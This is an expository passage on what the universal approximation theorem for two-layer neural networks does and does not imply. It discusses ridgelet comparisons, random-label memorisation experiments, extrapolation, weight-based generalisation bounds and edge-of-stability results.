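Sonoda, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *The global optimum of shallow neural network is attained by ridgelet transform*, compared trained inner weights with a ridgelet transform. In their main example, they drew 1,000 samples of sin(2πx) with added noise on [−1, 1] and trained 1,000 separate networks, each with ten tanh units. A plot of the inner weight, threshold and output weight of all 10,000 units showed a ten-pointed star, as did a plot of the ridgelet transform, which they computed from the same samples by numerical integration.

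They repeated the comparison for nine other one-input datasets, using tanh and ReLU units and two optimisation methods. With tanh, they reported a visual resemblance in all ten cases. For a square wave, the trained parameters gathered on a few sharp lines corresponding to its jumps. For pure noise, the parameters gathered where the unit is almost constant on [−1, 1].

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Sonoda and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They chose the number of units separately for each dataset and removed units with extremely large or small output weights, because these obscured the pattern. Any good fit to a square wave needs units that change near its jumps, so agreement there is only weak evidence of inversion.

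The theorem in the same paper concerns a different problem. It fixes a distribution of hidden units and minimises the mean squared error plus β times the integral of the squared density. This problem is convex, and its unique solution is

(β + S*S)^(−1) S*f,

where S turns a density into a network and S* computes the correlation of f with each unit. In the idealised case above, the solution contains a fraction λ/(λ + β) of each frequency, so a small penalty has much the same effect as a long training time. Sonoda and colleagues also state that, with ordinary volume as the distribution of units, every admissible ρ gives the minimum after rescaling. This cannot be correct, because the minimum is unique and different choices of ρ give different densities. The transform in their pictures used one convenient ρ, so it need not be the minimiser.

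Sonoda and colleagues study the shape of the global minimum, not whether training reaches it. They explain that training can follow only the part of the density's gradient that a finite network's parameters allow. That part can be zero at a local minimum even though a better density exists.

Lee looked for features of his own ReLU formula, which has no negative thresholds, in trained networks with several inputs. For the target |x|², with inputs centred at the origin, most of the trained thresholds were positive. When he moved the target and the inputs to another centre c, the thresholds had both signs, but the output constant stayed close to the target's value at c, which is zero. Both observations fit a version of the formula centred at c.

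His other target was

x_1² + x_2² + x_3² + x_1x_2x_3 + 10x_1⁴ + 10x_2⁴.

After training, the inner weights for x_3 varied much less than those for x_1 and x_2. Lee's formula can produce this pattern if we first rescale the coordinates to reduce the large fourth-degree terms. But the target changes most strongly with x_1 and x_2, so we would expect training to enlarge those weights even if training had no connection with the formula. Lee calls the agreement "far from conclusive" and also notes that we don't know which shift or rescaling to apply before comparing a trained network with his representation.

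## What does the theorem tell us about a trained network on new inputs?

Even if a trained network fits all n examples exactly, that fit alone does not determine the network's output at any other input. For every new input and every number, some two-layer network fits the same examples and outputs that number at the new input.

### Networks that fit any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that this takes surprisingly few weights:

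> For any n distinct points in R^d and any n values, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights takes those values at those points.

We give all the hidden units the same inner weight vector w, chosen so that the n products w·x_i are different, and number the points so that these products increase. We put the first threshold b_1 below w·x_1, and each later threshold b_k between w·x_(k−1) and w·x_k. Unit k is then zero at the first k − 1 points and positive at the k-th, so we can choose a_1 to fit the first value, then a_2 to fit the second without changing the first, and so on. The network has d shared inner weights, n thresholds and n output weights. If we apply the theorem to the n examples and one new point, we get a network that fits the examples and takes any value we choose at the new point.

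The size of the output weights depends on where the thresholds lie. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in the equations for the a_k, which is the smallest of the differences w·x_k − b_k, is not enough to bound these weights, although Zhang and colleagues suggest using it. If the products w·x_k are 1 apart and each threshold lies three-quarters of the way from one product to the next, the eigenvalue is ¼ for every n. But each new slope is −3 times the previous one plus a term from the data, so the weights can grow like 3^n. If each threshold instead comes immediately after the preceding product, the network joins the values with straight lines.

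To see whether ordinary training finds such arbitrary fits, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of two image collections with random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The results without weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting were:

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
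|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 ReLU units, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.5% |
| | random | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Inception (a convolutional network), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| | random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

With random labels, the test accuracy is no better than guessing. Training with the same settings took longer only by a small constant factor. In each pair, the run with true labels and the run with random labels use the same architecture, images and training method. Nothing they share, including universality, can by itself explain why one network does well on new images and the other doesn't.

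The 2n + d theorem does not explain how the first network in the table memorised its labels, because the theorem's construction would need 50,000 hidden units and the network had only 512. But each of those 512 units had its own inner weight vector, which gave the network about 1.2 million parameters in all. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), the question these experiments made more pressing still had no satisfactory answer.

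### Outside the region of the data

The theorem guarantees a small error only on a compact set K. For example, suppose K is the ball of radius r around the origin and ω is a unit vector. Adding the neuron 1,000·ReLU(ω·x − r) to a ReLU network leaves its output unchanged on K. But the output changes by 1,000 at x = (r + 1)ω, and the change grows without bound further out in that direction.

Every logistic network is bounded, but two that nearly agree on K can still differ by as much as we like outside it. Suppose K lies in the ball of radius r around the origin, and let ω be a unit vector. Adding the unit 10^6·σ(30(ω·x − r − 1)) to a network changes its output by almost a million at the point (r + 2)ω, but by less than 10^(−7) on K, which is too little for any test on inputs from K to detect in practice.

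Far from the data, the activation determines the general form of the output. Along any ray, the output of a ReLU network eventually becomes linear and that of a logistic network levels off, whatever function the network was meant to approximate.

We have seen that two-layer networks can approximate every continuous function that tends to zero at infinity, uniformly on all of R^d. Van Nuland also shows that they can't do this for a simple function that doesn't tend to zero. Let h(t) be a continuous function that is 0 for t ≤ 0, rises between t = 0 and t = 1, and is 1 for t ≥ 1. The product h(x_1)h(x_2) is a smoothed version of the logical AND. Every two-layer network with a continuous sigmoid differs from this product by at least ¼ somewhere in the plane.

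To prove this, take a direction v and add the network's limits far out along v and along −v. A sigmoid unit tends to 1 on one side and to 0 on the other, unless its ridges run parallel to v, so the sum of the two limits is the same for almost every v. For the smoothed AND, the sum is 1 if the coordinates of v have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. The network's sum differs from one of these values by at least ½, so in one of the two opposite directions its limit is wrong by at least ¼. The sum of ridge functions h(x_1)/2 + h(x_2)/2 − ¼ has a worst-case error of exactly ¼. A network can approximate the smoothed AND as closely as we like on any bounded square, but it then has an error of about ¼ or more somewhere outside the square. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the function on the whole plane.

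We can get a positive result for many more functions if we allow larger errors at distant inputs. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function*, divide the error at x by (1 + |x|)^γ for some γ > 0. If the activation is continuous, is not a polynomial and grows more slowly than |t|^γ, its networks can make this weighted error arbitrarily small for every continuous function that also grows more slowly than |x|^γ. With γ = 2, for example, ReLU networks can approximate the sine function in this sense, but a weighted error of 0.01 allows an actual error of 100 at |x| = 99.

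The same theorem shows that some network has a small average error over all of R^d if the inputs follow a probability distribution with light enough tails, such as a Gaussian. A small average error still allows large errors on inputs that are rare under that distribution, and it guarantees nothing if the distribution changes after training.

### Weight instead of width

If networks of unlimited width can fit anything, we need some other restriction to explain good predictions. Total weight is a natural candidate. Suppose that the labels y_i are random signs, and compare them with the output of a network with step units:

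(1/n) Σ_i y_i g(x_i) = Σ_k a_k · [(1/n) Σ_i y_i H(w_k·x_i − b_k)].

We leave out the constant c, which makes little difference. If the network fits the labels, the left side is 1. The right side is at most the total weight A = Σ|a_k| times the largest correlation between any single unit and the labels. With ten inputs and a million examples, hyperplanes can divide the examples in only a limited number of ways, so the largest correlation is at most about 0.016 on average. A network that fits the labels therefore needs a total weight of at least about 60, however many units it has.

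The Rademacher complexity of the class of networks is the largest value of the left side, averaged over random labels. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on the training examples and the expected error on new ones from the same distribution. A standard theorem bounds this gap by a multiple of the Rademacher complexity plus a small term. For networks of unlimited weight, the complexity is too large to give a useful bound, as the random-label experiments suggest. Limiting A makes the complexity small when there are enough examples.

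In 1996, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound of this kind for classification with labels 1 and −1. For two-layer sigmoid networks of any width with total output weight at most A, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most

(share of training examples that are wrong or have |g(x)| < γ) + order (A/γ)·√(d/n),

apart from logarithms. The margin γ matters because we could otherwise make A tiny by scaling down the output, which leaves every classification unchanged. The proof uses Maurey's sampling argument, which lets a much smaller network stand in for a million units with small weights.

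Bartlett concluded that his result supports weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training error. For ReLU networks, we have already seen that minimising the squared weights amounts to minimising the total weight with inner weights of length one. If the width is unlimited, training with weight decay is therefore, as Ongie and colleagues put it, the same as minimising

(training error of f) + λ · (representational cost of f)

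over all functions f, provided that we find the minimum. The width has disappeared from the problem. Among functions that fit equally well, weight decay prefers the one with the smallest cost.

The one-direction network that joins values with straight lines shows how strong this preference can be. With 100 units, it fits 100 equally spaced points on [0,1] exactly, whatever their values. If the values are random labels 1 and −1, the absolute values of its output weights add up to about 20,000. If the values come from sin(2πx), the sum is about 31. As the number of points n increases, the first sum grows like n² and the second hardly changes.

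This does not completely explain the experiments. Bartlett's theorem assumes bounded units, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not cover their ReLU networks. Later results cover ReLU networks with small weights, but their bounds can be too weak to be useful. With 50,000 images of 2,352 pixel values each, our estimate for step units rules out only total weights below about 1.6.

Weight decay also made little difference. The network with 512 hidden units reached 50.4% test accuracy with it and 50.5% without it, and with weight decay at its usual strength, the network still fit 99.2% of the random labels. If small weights explain why the networks trained without weight decay did well, something else in training must have kept the weights small. Comparing norms between methods can also mislead. For exact linear fits to a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the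 norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

### Flat minima and the shape of the data

The step size of gradient descent imposes one such restriction. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the curvature of the training error in that direction. If λ exceeds 2/η, the displacement grows, so gradient descent can settle only at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, called stable minima. In practice, the largest curvature often rises during training and then hovers near this limit, which is called the "edge of stability".

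Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out what stability implies for a two-layer ReLU network with inner weights rescaled to length one:

> Σ_k |a_k| q(w_k, b_k) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L).

Here R is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs, and L is half the mean squared error on the training examples. For each side of the unit's hyperplane, let p be the share of all inputs on that side, m their mean distance from the hyperplane and c their mean position. Then q is the smaller of the two sides' values of p²·m·√(1 + |c|²). In the Radon formula for representational cost, q appears as an extra factor inside the integral.

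Stability therefore limits a weighted version of the total weight, which constrains units that separate only a few examples from the rest only weakly. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball, the weighting factor q is roughly (1 − |t|)^(d+2) for a threshold t. In ten dimensions, a unit with threshold ½ can have about 4,000 times the output weight of a unit with threshold 0 and add the same amount to the weighted total.

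In high dimensions, this loophole is large. A ball has exponentially many separate caps near its surface, and a network can place a tall, rarely active unit on each. Liang and colleagues prove that, with n examples in d dimensions, the generalisation gap of stable minima shrinks to zero at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no general guarantee for all stable minima can be better than order n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions with small weights, they cite a rate of n^(−1/4) in every dimension. With 100 input dimensions, halving the gap at these rates takes at least 2^50.5 (about 10^15) times as many examples for stable minima, and 16 times as many for solutions with small weights.

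The lower bound concerns the worst stable network, and gradient descent might find a better one. To test this, the researchers trained 2,048 ReLU units on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1 added to the labels. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples, while its weights stayed large. They call this "neural shattering". The mean squared error was about 1.1, compared with 0.055 in a run with weight decay. That run also used a much smaller step size, 0.01, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The paper calls both figures training errors, but they make sense only as errors against the noiseless function, where a network that fits the noisy labels exactly has an error of about 1.

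The result depends on the shape of the data, and real images do not fill a ball uniformly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that when the inputs lie on a sphere, the stability condition can fail to rule out any labels. Each input x_i then lies in a small cap that contains no other input, so we can assign it a hidden unit that is active only there. We give this unit output weight 1 or −1 and let its value at x_i be |y_i|. The squared derivatives of the network's output at x_i with respect to the unit's parameters add up to y_i² + 2. Since no two examples share a hidden unit, the largest curvature is at most (D² + 2)/n, where D is a bound on the absolute values of the labels. Training the constant c as well raises this bound by 1. So if n is large, every set of labels has an exact fit that is stable for every step size up to nearly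 2.

If the inputs instead lie on a few m-dimensional balls inside R^d, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)) for any d. A hyperplane through the middle of such a ball has many examples on both sides, so stability limits the weight of the corresponding unit. The researchers compared the two cases with inputs in 50 dimensions and noise of variance 1. On a sphere, the network's error against the noiseless function was 1.02, so it had memorised the noise. On a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Many units in the network trained on the lines were active on 10% to 40% of the examples, while on the sphere most were active on less than 10%.

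Images of handwritten digits are only approximately low-dimensional, but they showed a similar effect. When trained on 30,000 inputs with noisy labels from the same underlying function, a network quickly fitted the noise if the inputs were Gaussian, but resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps if they were digits. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that networks began to fit images of random pixels sooner than real images with random labels. However, the theorems cover only two-layer networks, and the upper bounds are not tight.

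A more recent experiment suggests that flatness affects different parts of a dataset differently. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, they continued training one copy as before and halved the step size for another. The copy that stayed at the edge learned typical images and images near the class boundary more slowly than the other copy. It was faster to learn distorted images and deliberately mislabelled typical images, which it could only memorise. Most of this difference disappeared when they distorted each image in its own random direction instead of a shared one. The effect was also weaker with more classes.

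### Common inferences from the theorem

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but learning a function also requires finding them from data. The common summary that a neural network can learn anything therefore does not follow from the theorem. The theorem lets us choose the width and weights with full knowledge of the function, whereas a learner has finitely many examples and a training method that may not find the weights. Berzal says that approximation theorems guarantee neither successful training nor generalisation. If the labels are random, even perfect training does not help predict the labels of new images, because the training examples contain no information about them.

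The theorem is also a poor explanation for the success of deep learning, because universality doesn't distinguish neural networks from less successful methods. Polynomials and sums of sines and cosines are universal too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a method with a fixed Gaussian kernel reached 54% test accuracy, slightly more than the two-layer network's 50.5%, and Inception reached 85.8%. All three fitted the training labels exactly, so the ability to fit cannot account for the differences. Nor is universality necessary for good results in a particular task. As we saw, the activation t², which is not universal, is hardly worse in practice than the universal t² + 10^(−6) sin t.

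Another inference is that if a network reproduces the outputs of some system, it must work in the same way inside. This would be true only if a function determined the network that computes it. On [−1, 1], the function x equals both

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − 1.

In the first network, one unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. In the second, a single unit is active throughout the interval. Deleting the first unit of the first network changes its outputs only for positive inputs, while deleting the second network's only unit makes its output constant. Outside the interval, at x = −3, the first network outputs −3 and the second outputs −1. Matching outputs on K therefore doesn't tell us what each unit does or how the network will respond to inputs outside K. The same caution applies when a network matches a person's answers.

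The feed-forward block of a transformer contains a two-layer network, but its width is fixed in a given model, whereas the theorem lets the width grow as needed. The theorem therefore does not imply that a single block can compute any function of its input. For example, a block with 4,096 inputs and outputs and 16,384 hidden units has 2^27 weights, apart from thresholds and constants. At 16 bits each, these weights hold 2^31 bits. Suppose we let 32 of the inputs each be 1 or −1 and assign an arbitrary sign to each of the 2^32 combinations. Specifying the signs takes 2^32 bits, so the block can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible assignments, however we train it.

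Even with unlimited width, the block could not do everything a transformer must do. It processes the vector at each position in the text separately, so it cannot compare two words unless an earlier attention layer has put information about both into the same vector.
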